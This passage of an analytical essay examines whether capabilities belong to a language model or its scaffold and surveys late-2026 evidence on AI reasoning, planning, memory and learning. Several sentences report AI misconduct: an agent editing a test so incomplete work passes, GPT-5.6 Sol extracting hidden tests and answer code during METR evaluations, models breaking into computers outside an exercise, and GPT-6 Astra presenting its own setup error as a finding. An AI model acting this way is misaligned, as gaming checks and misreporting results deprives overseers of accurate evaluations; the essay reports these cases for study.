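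The pen experiment would make a good test of whether a model internalises its tools. Some copies of the model would practise with a notes file and then lose it, while others would practise without one and then receive it. If the scaffold clears the context window after practice, a model with frozen weights must perform the same whatever it practised, so the test is informative only if the scaffold keeps the window or the weights change. A model that updates its weights might do better without the file after practising with it, as abacus users do without an abacus, or it might come to depend on the file and do worse, as the students did without the pen.

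## Does the intelligence belong to the model or to the whole system?

Hutchins held that the whole cockpit remembered its landing speeds, although the pilots' own memories were no better than before. With any addition to a language model, people can likewise disagree about whether the resulting ability belongs to the model or to the whole system, meaning the model together with its scaffold and tools. Suppose an agent writes a note on Friday and uses it on Monday. On one view, an ability belongs to the model only if the model has it without the addition, so the notes file is an aid and the model still forgets. On the other view, the ability belongs to the system, so the agent remembers.

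Whether intelligence is attributed to the model or to the whole system affects what a test score measures. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold than in another. Both scores are accurate if they measure two different systems, but at least one is a poor measure if they are meant to capture the model's ability. The choice also affects whether engineers have supplied a missing component, such as memory. If an agent reliably uses what it recorded days earlier, the system has memory, but someone who judges the model alone would say that engineers have supplied a substitute and that memory is still missing.

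Neither answer works if we apply it strictly. Even a one-sentence reply comes from a system, because a separate program has to pick each token. But if the system includes everything connected to the model, an agent that can email a mathematician would count as good at mathematics.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people since the 1990s. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen with a button, including the time to select the button. They often press it just to find out whether the shape would fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part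 of the player's thinking, and they ask why the button's work should be any different.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers's general rule, the parity principle, is that we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would count it as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and she remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if his brain had been no different.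 They accept that this may stretch the ordinary meaning of "belief" but think the wider meaning is more useful in explanations.

Clark and Chalmers don't think that every book or website is part of its reader's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's and relies on a notebook to remember things. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily look things up in it, automatically trusts what he finds, and consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down.

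### A memory file in place of the notebook

An AI agent's memory file can meet the condition of constant use if the scaffold loads it into the context window at the start of every session. The file is less likely to meet that condition if the model has to decide to open it. An agent can still fail to act on a correct note, as *When Does Memory Help?* found.

A model can access text in its context window at least as easily as Otto can look something up in his notebook. A large archive is different because the agent has to retrieve text from it. Clark and Chalmers imagine someone with a poor connection to her own memory and still credit her with beliefs, but they would hesitate if she had to struggle to remember and got mixed results. Retrieval that often returns outdated facts, as in StaleBench, seems closer to the second case.

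Some models meet the condition of automatic trust even when they shouldn't, as Qwen2.5 did when it followed outdated memories over current facts. Gertler and colleagues also warn that attackers can plant instructions in text that a tool brings into the context window. Engineers therefore have good reason to make an agent check what it reads, but checking weakens the automatic trust that made Otto's notebook part of his mind. Someone could tamper with Otto's notebook too, and Clark and Chalmers leave open whether he would then believe the new entry.

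The last condition requires past conscious acceptance. Whether models are conscious is a separate dispute, but we can ask instead whether the model judged the information correct when it wrote the note. Its own notes can pass this test, unlike a company handbook. A developer may also replace the model and keep the file, so the new model relies on notes that a different one accepted, a complication Otto doesn't face. Clark and Chalmers are unsure that past conscious acceptance is necessary.

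A short file that the model writes and the scaffold always loads therefore comes close to meeting all four conditions. That is a good reason to credit the agent with remembering the facts in the file, but not with learning a job. Otto's notebook gives him an address, but he already knows how to read, cross a city and visit a museum. He also already has a mind, and skeptics may doubt that a language model has anything equivalent.

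### The pencil and the mathematician

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was "coupled to the mathematician". The joke illustrates what they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is concluding that something is part of a thinker's mind because it is closely connected to the thinker. The nerve cells that control a muscle, for example, are closely connected to it but aren't part of it.

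Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on the kind of process inside it. They propose that thinking must involve *nonderived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. The word "museum" in Otto's notebook means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but Adams and Aizawa argue that a thought about a museum gets its meaning differently. They add that brains process information on different principles from notebooks and electronic devices. They accept that a mind could extend into its tools, but see no good evidence that human minds do.

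In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a single nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, although it is part of an animal that does. On his view, the right kind of connection makes the notebook part of a thinking system, even though the notebook doesn't think by itself. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed text in their heads and read them later. We would presumably count this as memory, even though the stored words depend on convention as much as the words in Otto's notebook do.

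Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, points out that a *cognitive system* might extend into the world even if *cognition*, the thinking itself, does not. This leaves room for a middle position, which fits an agent's notes file well. The system that includes the file can remember, even though nothing resembling thought happens in the file between sessions.

Adams and Aizawa are right that constant use of a tool is not enough to make it part of the thinking system, which is also why an agent with a mathematician's email address doesn't count as a mathematician. But a skeptic who wants to draw the line around a language model's weights needs a reason other than their test, which requires nonderived content. The test would exclude the notes file, because its words have conventional meanings, but it might also exclude the model, since it is far from clear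 that the numbers inside a network have nonderived content.

Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher offer a more practical test in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they require the whole system to take responsibility for what its parts represent. For an agent, this could mean correcting a note when the evidence contradicts it. The agents in Epoch AI's board game did this poorly.

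### Searle's rulebook

Whether a system can have something its parts lack is also the central issue in a famous argument against machine understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and rules in English for which symbols to send out in response to those that come in. He knows no Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, so he concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

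The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also finds it absurd that adding some "bits of paper" to a person who doesn't understand Chinese could create a system that does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in The New York Review of Books that nobody claims the paper gives the man himself any special power.

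Dennett is right that we can't conclude a system doesn't understand just because one of its parts doesn't. Clark makes the same point with his example of the nerve cell. But good answers don't prove the system understands either, as Searle says, because the dispute is about whether good answers are proof of understanding.

It is easier to say who has the *ability* to answer questions in Chinese, because Searle grants that the answers are good. He couldn't produce them without the rules, so the ability belongs to him and the rules together. Once he has memorized the rules, he has the ability alone. Similarly, a larger model can sometimes learn through training to do what a scaffold did for it. Most items on the skeptics' list, such as planning and lasting memory, are abilities in this sense, so Searle's argument gives little reason to deny that a system has them, though it might support a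 deeper objection about understanding.

The programmers who wrote the rules are not in the room at all, although the answers depend on their skill.

### How much credit belongs to the designers?

Engineers usually attribute the intelligence to the whole system. Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, use the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is everything except the model. Gertler and colleagues likewise treat a test score as a property of the model and harness together. On one set of 50 programming tasks they cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 percent (one task) in the scaffold OpenCode and 12 percent (six tasks) in Cursor. That difference is only five tasks, but they also report a much larger difference in behaviour. In one OpenAI evaluation, models' tendency to break into computers outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold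 when the models ran with a released product's scaffold and instructions.

For someone buying or regulating an agent, the whole system is clearly the right thing to test, because that is what people will use. Testing it doesn't require a theory of the mind. Zhou and colleagues take from Clark and Chalmers only the idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance.

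But a score for the pair doesn't show where the performance came from. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program that ARC Prize released to make this point. It scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying people's moves, even though it can't learn a game.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already explained why such scores mislead. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Similarly, a program from the 1960s called ANALOGY could solve puzzles from human intelligence tests because its developer had worked out how to solve them. Chollet therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalization:

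- *System-centric generalization* is the ability to handle situations that the system has not met before.
- *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

A scaffold with good instructions for a known kind of game can give a model the first without the second. ARC Prize argues that when a system has such built-in knowledge, its score measures "the developer's cleverness". In an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, gave a similar reason for testing models without such help.

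This is a strong argument against specialized scaffolds, but it applies to weights too. Chollet points out that developers can also use unlimited training data to give a system skill. *ARC-AGI-3* objects both to scaffolds that contain strategies for its games and to training on many imitations of those games. On this view, it matters how specifically people prepared the system for the task, whether they did so through the scaffold or the weights.

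ARC Prize's original rules didn't quite follow this principle. They gave models no tools, but allowed for the possibility that a company's model used tools on the company's own servers, where ARC Prize couldn't see them. Software that counted as outside help could therefore count as part of the model if it ran on those servers. In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user compared refusing all scaffolds with refusing chain of thought on the first ARC test, and expected that models would soon learn to build their own scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra partly did this by writing programs for the games.

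A general scaffold can also produce a very high score. Strands Agents reports 99.95 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 5, using a scaffold that it also supplies to developers for ordinary products. This is evidence that a large gain from a scaffold need not come from its designers' knowledge of the games. The evidence would be stronger if the score came from the hidden games, since anyone can study the public ones.

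### Four questions about an added part

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about anything that engineers add to a model:

1. Who designed it, and did they know the task?
2. Does it help with tasks that its designers had not seen?
3. Did the model choose when to use it, what to give it and whether to accept the result?
4. What remains when someone removes it?

The last question needs two experiments, one that removes the added part and one that removes the model or replaces it with a simple fixed rule. The first isn't enough because, as Clark and Chalmers note, taking away an external aid lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would, so a drop doesn't show which part did the thinking. Let *M* be the score with the model alone, *P* the score with the added part alone, and *B* the score with both. If *P* is about equal to *B*, the added part accounts for most of the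 performance. If *M* is about equal to *B*, the model does. If *B* is much higher than both *M* and *P*, the ability belongs to the combination.

In Jung and Son's Battleship experiment, the agent won about as many games when fixed rules replaced the model, so *P* is about equal to *B*. In contrast, GPT-5.4 solved far more PlanBench problems with a conventional planner than without one. The planner alone would have solved none, because it can't read a problem stated in English. Here the ability to solve the problems as stated belongs to the combination of model and planner.

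The four questions give different answers for four common additions:

| Added part | Who designed it? | Does it help with new tasks? | What does the model choose? | What remains without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Engineers, for arithmetic in general | Yes, with any calculation | When to use it and what to enter | The model can still set out the calculation |
| Chess engine | Programmers, for chess | New positions, but no other game | Whether to call it | The model plays worse, but the engine plays just as well without the model |
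| Notebook the model writes | Programmers supply the file and the model writes the contents | Yes, if words can express what helps | What to record | The model can still take notes, but later sessions can't use them |
| Planner built by hand for one game | People who know the game | No | Little or nothing | The model has to plan by itself |

To find the price of the $80 coat after a 25 percent discount and 10 percent tax, the model has to enter 80 × 0.75 × 1.1 in the calculator, and choosing that calculation is the model's contribution. The calculator returns 66 whoever enters it, so the reliable arithmetic belongs to the whole system.

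The chess engine leaves the model with much less to do. If the model only passes on the position and repeats the engine's move, the skill is the engine's. Changing a rule of the game would make this obvious, because the engine's advice would become unreliable, while a model that could play chess itself should be able to adjust. If the model noticed the problem and wrote a new engine for the changed game, it would deserve credit for that.

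The notebook gives the system memory, but the skill of taking notes comes from the model. Credit therefore depends on which model wrote the notes. When Gemini 3.7 Flash played the ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.6's manuals, much of the credit for working out the games belonged to GPT-5.6. Although no person wrote the manuals, they were still help from a designer outside Gemini.

If people build a planner by hand for one game, the model deserves almost no credit for the planning. A general planner better supports the view that the intelligence belongs to the whole system, because it works on any problem the model can translate correctly. If the model writes the planner itself, as Astra did for a maze game, it deserves much of the credit for the planning, although it still needs a computer to run the program.

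It will become harder to tell who designed a part. Gertler and colleagues point out that developers already train some models with particular scaffolds, and some agents edit their own. Seong and colleagues propose a loop in which one agent attempts a task, a second looks for faults, and a third rewrites the scaffold. After several rounds, the loop keeps the best-scoring version. No person has to know how to do the task, but the scaffold may still fit that task too closely. The paper proposes testing whether the method adapts quickly to unseen tasks, but gives no results. Performance on new tasks is therefore better evidence of general ability than who designed the parts.

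Even a part that the model designs, chooses and uses on new tasks may add no ability. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that incomplete work passes. The agent's success rate would rise on every job it checked this way and fall again if someone restored the old test, but its work would be no better. The four questions are useful only when the score comes from a test the agent can't change.

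## Which of the missing components had been supplied by late 2026?

People use whole systems, so it makes sense to ask first whether any system built on a language model performs each function on the skeptics' list. In the table, a component is *supplied* if some such system does about as well as a skilled person on most tasks that need it, *partly supplied* if this is true only for some kinds of task or only to a limited degree, and *not supplied* if no tested system comes close. The verdicts are as of early December 2026.

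| Missing component | Main addition | Verdict | What still falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reasoning | Reasoning training | Supplied | Knowing when to drop an idea |
| Planning | Reasoning training, sometimes an external planner | Partly supplied | Projects without a clear goal or a quick test of success |
| A model of an unfamiliar environment | Reasoning training and a scaffold that keeps earlier reasoning | Partly supplied | Anything less orderly than a game with fixed rules |
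| Lasting memory | Notes, retrieval and compaction | Partly supplied | Choosing what to keep, replacing old facts and using what was stored |
| Learning from users in general | Frequent post-training on real use | Partly supplied | Gains are small and the evidence comes mostly from one company |
| Learning one particular job over months | Notes, long context and adapters | Not supplied | Most of the improvement that practice brings a person |

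LeCun's list also includes understanding the physical world. The table leaves it out because nearly all the evidence comes from text, code and simple games.

### A scorecard from October 2025

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a useful starting point, partly because its 33 authors include Bengio and Marcus, two well-known critics of language models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists developed from a century of human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points.

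| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The biggest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, which includes planning. GPT-5 missed three points, two on induction and one on *adaptation*, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

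Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The sample questions would be easy for a colleague, such as what was on yesterday's grocery list or how the draft novel they read yesterday ended. An agent with a notes file could answer the first if it had written the list down. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of counting such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They say a very long context window can disguise a lack of memory storage, but is expensive, can overload the model's attention and doesn't scale to work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They make a similar complaint about retrieval. They would accept a module, such as an adapter, that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

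Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, writes more bluntly that many models use these methods to "fake persistence". That is too harsh on the system as a whole, because if someone asks for Friday's grocery list on Monday and gets it, the system has remembered the list, wherever it was stored. But the practical warning has held up well, since agents with notes and retrieval still follow outdated facts and overlook correct ones. "Partly supplied" therefore seems a fairer verdict on memory than zero.

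Reynolds also objects to adding up the scores, because a good result elsewhere can hide a zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines averages that penalize weak abilities to different degrees, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to about 24 percent.

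In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so later progress has to be judged from other tests. There has clearly been progress on the missing point for adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to work out hidden rules from what happens, and ARC Prize found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could do this almost perfectly in a scaffold that kept its reasoning.

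### Reasoning and the mathematics of 2026

GPT-5 earned its full marks in mathematics for work that a well-educated adult might do. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That benchmark consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Proofs of open problems are even better evidence of reasoning, because no model could have memorized them.

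One such proof settled a conjecture from 2008 about how much faster quantum computers can be. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the startup Physical Superintelligence built a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model, and that the system had a proof by the third day. Humans supplied the scaffold and a precise statement of the problem, among other things. The ability to find the proof therefore belongs to the whole system, but nobody could have built the proof into the scaffold, because nobody knew it.

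In November, Claude and the number theorist Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A joint proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, but the length of this one is informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that it first ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

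Leading models' context windows held about a million tokens in August. Even at one token per line, the first version would have filled such a window 17 times, so a model with that window could not have read it all at once, and the finished parts had to be kept in files. Mathematics is unusually well suited to storing work this way because Lean can check each part before the model builds on it, whereas an office agent relying on last week's notes has no such guarantee that they are correct.

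A model can clearly get through a chain of reasoning this long when a verifier checks every step, though LeCun's compounding-error argument implies that it almost never will. The results also refute the claim that language models only retrieve what they have memorized. They don't show that models reason equally well without a verifier, but the models' high scores on law school reasoning questions, even without a chain of thought, suggest that the ability isn't confined to mathematics.

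Checking still requires people. OpenAI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a Lean version and a 1,147-page written version. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version by 12 November, but OpenAI had not yet released the written one. People also have to judge whether the formal statement is the one physicists care about.

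### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of whether agents can carry out long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the agent's chance of success has the form

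*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent will complete 80 percent of two-hour tasks. Two hours is the time a person would need, and agents usually finish several times faster.

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips can't explain this pattern. Running the agent again would help with the mixed third, but the tasks it always failed evidently needed something it couldn't do.

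The estimates depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated horizon rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If an agent completes nearly every task, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

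Cheating is another difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested that way. In one task, Sol used its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and counts such runs, so METR had no single figure for the length of task Sol could complete without cheating.

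METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is partly about how hard this measurement has become. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

These results are strong evidence that agents can plan, at least when a program can check the outcome. By the spring of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was already solving about as many formal planning puzzles as the best conventional planner. But the tasks in METR's main set are more self-contained than most jobs, with clearer instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. The people whose times set the standard also had little background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new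 hire could do in two hours. An experienced colleague might need much less time. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn a job, because the people in the comparison hadn't learned it either.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google about how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-scale horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-scale figures are task lengths estimated from scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and the conversion may account for some of the gap. But much of the gap is probably real, given METR's own finding about work that people judge as a whole.

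### Work that people grade by hand

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automating these jobs. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

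While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't produce any answer. Astra missed this obvious sign that its own setup was wrong and presented the failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's capabilities index. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

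That last habit may explain why they revised so little. A model that rates its first draft above a good human one is unlikely to rewrite it. Adding a review step to the scaffold won't help much if the same model does the reviewing, because it will catch only a small share of the errors (*c* in the compounding-error formula). This is the main reason to count planning as only partly supplied. The models can find a sequence of steps that leads to a stated goal, but they are much worse at recognizing when a plan isn't worth following.

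The test is limited because it comes from a single organization and its graders may prefer work in their own house style. The test also shows rapid progress. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. In November, two Claude models also matched a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre.

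In another Epoch test, agents tried to discover a training technique that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Researchers had already published the technique, but the tested models had never seen it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the improvement the human researchers had found, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. A program could measure the result, so the lack of a verifier can't be the whole explanation. But each experiment was slower and more expensive than checking a line of proof, so the agents had far fewer chances to learn from failure.

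### Memory without much improvement

Agents can now keep facts for as long as their files last, but they are much worse at learning from experience. In the 2026 Continual Learning Bench, the best system, which ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. In earlier runs of Epoch's board game, longer practice had made little difference, but by October newer models were learning more from practice.

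Fable 5.1 still lacked the taste needed for Epoch's design task. It received many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a crowded chart with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a simple and clear one. Patel's editors had to pick up the same kind of taste, and neither a rule nor examples were enough to teach it to Fable.

Cursor's frequent retraining is the main evidence for learning from users in general. Engram's adapters come closer to learning a particular job, but the company has published no figures showing a model steadily improving at one. If it published such figures, the verdict of "not supplied" could change quickly.

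### Knowing when not to answer

Skeptics also complain that language models make things up. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as part of memory retrieval, and gave GPT-5 none of the four points available for avoiding it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the problem with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm looks at the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and defines the "hallucination rate" as the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

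| Model | Reasoning effort | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | October | 4% |

The rate doesn't show how often a model is wrong overall. A model that knows 90 percent of the answers and guesses on 59 percent of the rest is wrong on 5.9 percent of all questions. One that knows only half the answers and guesses on 11 percent of the rest is wrong on 5.5 percent. But the first model's user has more reason to worry when a question is difficult, because that model usually answers even when it doesn't know.

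Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, was more positive about reliability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. His experience doesn't conflict with the test results, because he was describing a different model doing practical work, often with material it could consult. Retrieval can reduce the need to guess, but only if the model looks things up when it should.

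The large differences between companies' models suggest that a model trained to predict text doesn't have to guess. If one leading language model guesses on 4 percent of the questions it can't answer and another on 59 percent, much of the difference probably comes from what their developers rewarded in post-training.

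## Do added components leave a core deficit untouched?

Skeptics who believe in a core deficit, one that would remain after engineers had supplied every function on their list, seldom set their argument out in steps. But most versions fit the same pattern:

1. General intelligence requires some ability X.
2. With added parts, a language model gets the results of X only where people have supplied the knowledge, the training tasks or the verifiers.
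3. A system that had X would get those results without such help.
4. So X is still missing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but how well supported they are depends on what X is. If X is the ability to learn a particular job over several months, premise 2 has good support, since no tested system does this nearly as well as a person. If X is the ability to reason, premise 3 is doubtful, because people also reason badly about subjects they don't know.

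### Knowledge and checkable answers

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that language models lack reasoning that doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. It says a reasoning model can automate a domain if the base model knows enough about it and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Otherwise people first have to collect the knowledge and build the verifiers, which is expensive, so automation comes first to domains where it is likely to pay. In ARC Prize's view, models still depend on training for particular tasks, though they now learn chains of reasoning for each task rather than just its answers. It thinks human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way.

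The contrast with people is overstated. A good lawyer usually can't work out whether a bridge will hold. ARC Prize also designed its games to require only "core knowledge", such as that objects persist, shapes have an inside and an outside, and some things act with intent. Everyone tested at its centre had years of practice with these ideas. The human scores therefore show that people can reason well without specialist knowledge, but not that they can reason without any knowledge.

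ARC Prize's two conditions don't always go together, so we can check them separately. The table gives one result from 2026 for each combination.

| | A program can check the result | People have to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Training covers the subject well** | Open problems in mathematics: models have helped to prove several | Scoring philosophical arguments: models did worse than people |
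| **Training covers it poorly** | ARC-AGI-3 games: nearly perfect scores when the scaffold kept the model's reasoning | Epoch AI's style of chart: a crowded chart, despite many examples |

If both conditions were necessary, models would succeed only at mathematics. The proofs of 2026 don't contradict ARC Prize's view, because mathematics has a huge literature and reliable proof checkers. The games are a better objection, unless developers had trained their models on imitations of them. ARC Prize's paper describes how a developer could do this, by having a model invent similar tasks, solve them and train on the verified solutions, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize reported no sign of such training in GPT-6 Astra. One example of each combination is weak evidence, but it suggests that the lack of a verifier now limits models more than the lack of knowledge does.

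### Training one skill at a time

Patel thinks language models lack the human ability to learn on the job. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that AI companies pay other firms to build environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

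Developers' spending on exercises written by experts is decent evidence that models in 2025 couldn't learn skills on the job, though it is little guide to how long that will last. One reply is that it's more efficient to teach a common skill once. If an agent could learn a spreadsheet program on the job with $100 of computing, a million customers teaching it separately would spend $100 million, so the developer should build the skill in. But this doesn't explain why the developer would pay experts, because one copy could learn the program for $100 and pass the skill to all the others.

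Patel's case is stronger for skills that only one workplace needs. He describes a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel agrees, but thinks it would never be worth building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, when a new technician would learn from a few comments.

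Patel also considers the idea that companies need only train an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how machines can learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. That doesn't follow, since people can design a system that does what they can't, as AlphaGo's programmers did. But the evidence so far supports Patel, since Epoch AI's agents fell far short when they looked for a training technique that human researchers had already found.

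### Understanding linear algebra from a textbook

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that real understanding of a new idea has to be in the weights. He proposes an experiment in which developers train a model on text stripped of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer. A person with the same books could make progress after some weeks or months. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long its chain of thought.

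Byrnes's reason is that the model rereads the books from scratch for every token it writes, with the same weights and a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. He thinks the model would run out of layers before it got through these steps. Its own notes wouldn't help, because they would be as unintelligible on the next pass as the textbooks.

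A commenter replied that a model could write explanations suited to its own early layers. Once it had a good short account of what a matrix does, the next idea might take fewer steps. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing such accounts and for noticing when one hasn't worked. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs support this reply by showing that a long enough chain of thought removes the limit on how many steps can build on one another. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation this way, but he thinks it would be following a procedure without understanding it. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, which Byrnes says nobody has run.

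Byrnes's argument, even if right, applies only to models with frozen weights. He leaves open whether a system that collects its own data and retrains itself could learn properly. In an October 2025 talk, transcribed in Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to call weight training as a tool when a problem is too big for its context window. Such a tool would be an added component, so what Byrnes says language models lack may be something engineers can add. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

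### A quarter of intelligence

Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with him. The fraction may refer to the four parts of an agent that he had described to Patel. A *policy* decides what to do, a *value function* estimates how well things are going in the long run, *perception* builds a sense of the current situation, and a *transition model* predicts what each action will lead to. A language model is most like a policy, because Sutton says its next token is what it should say, not a prediction of how the world will respond.

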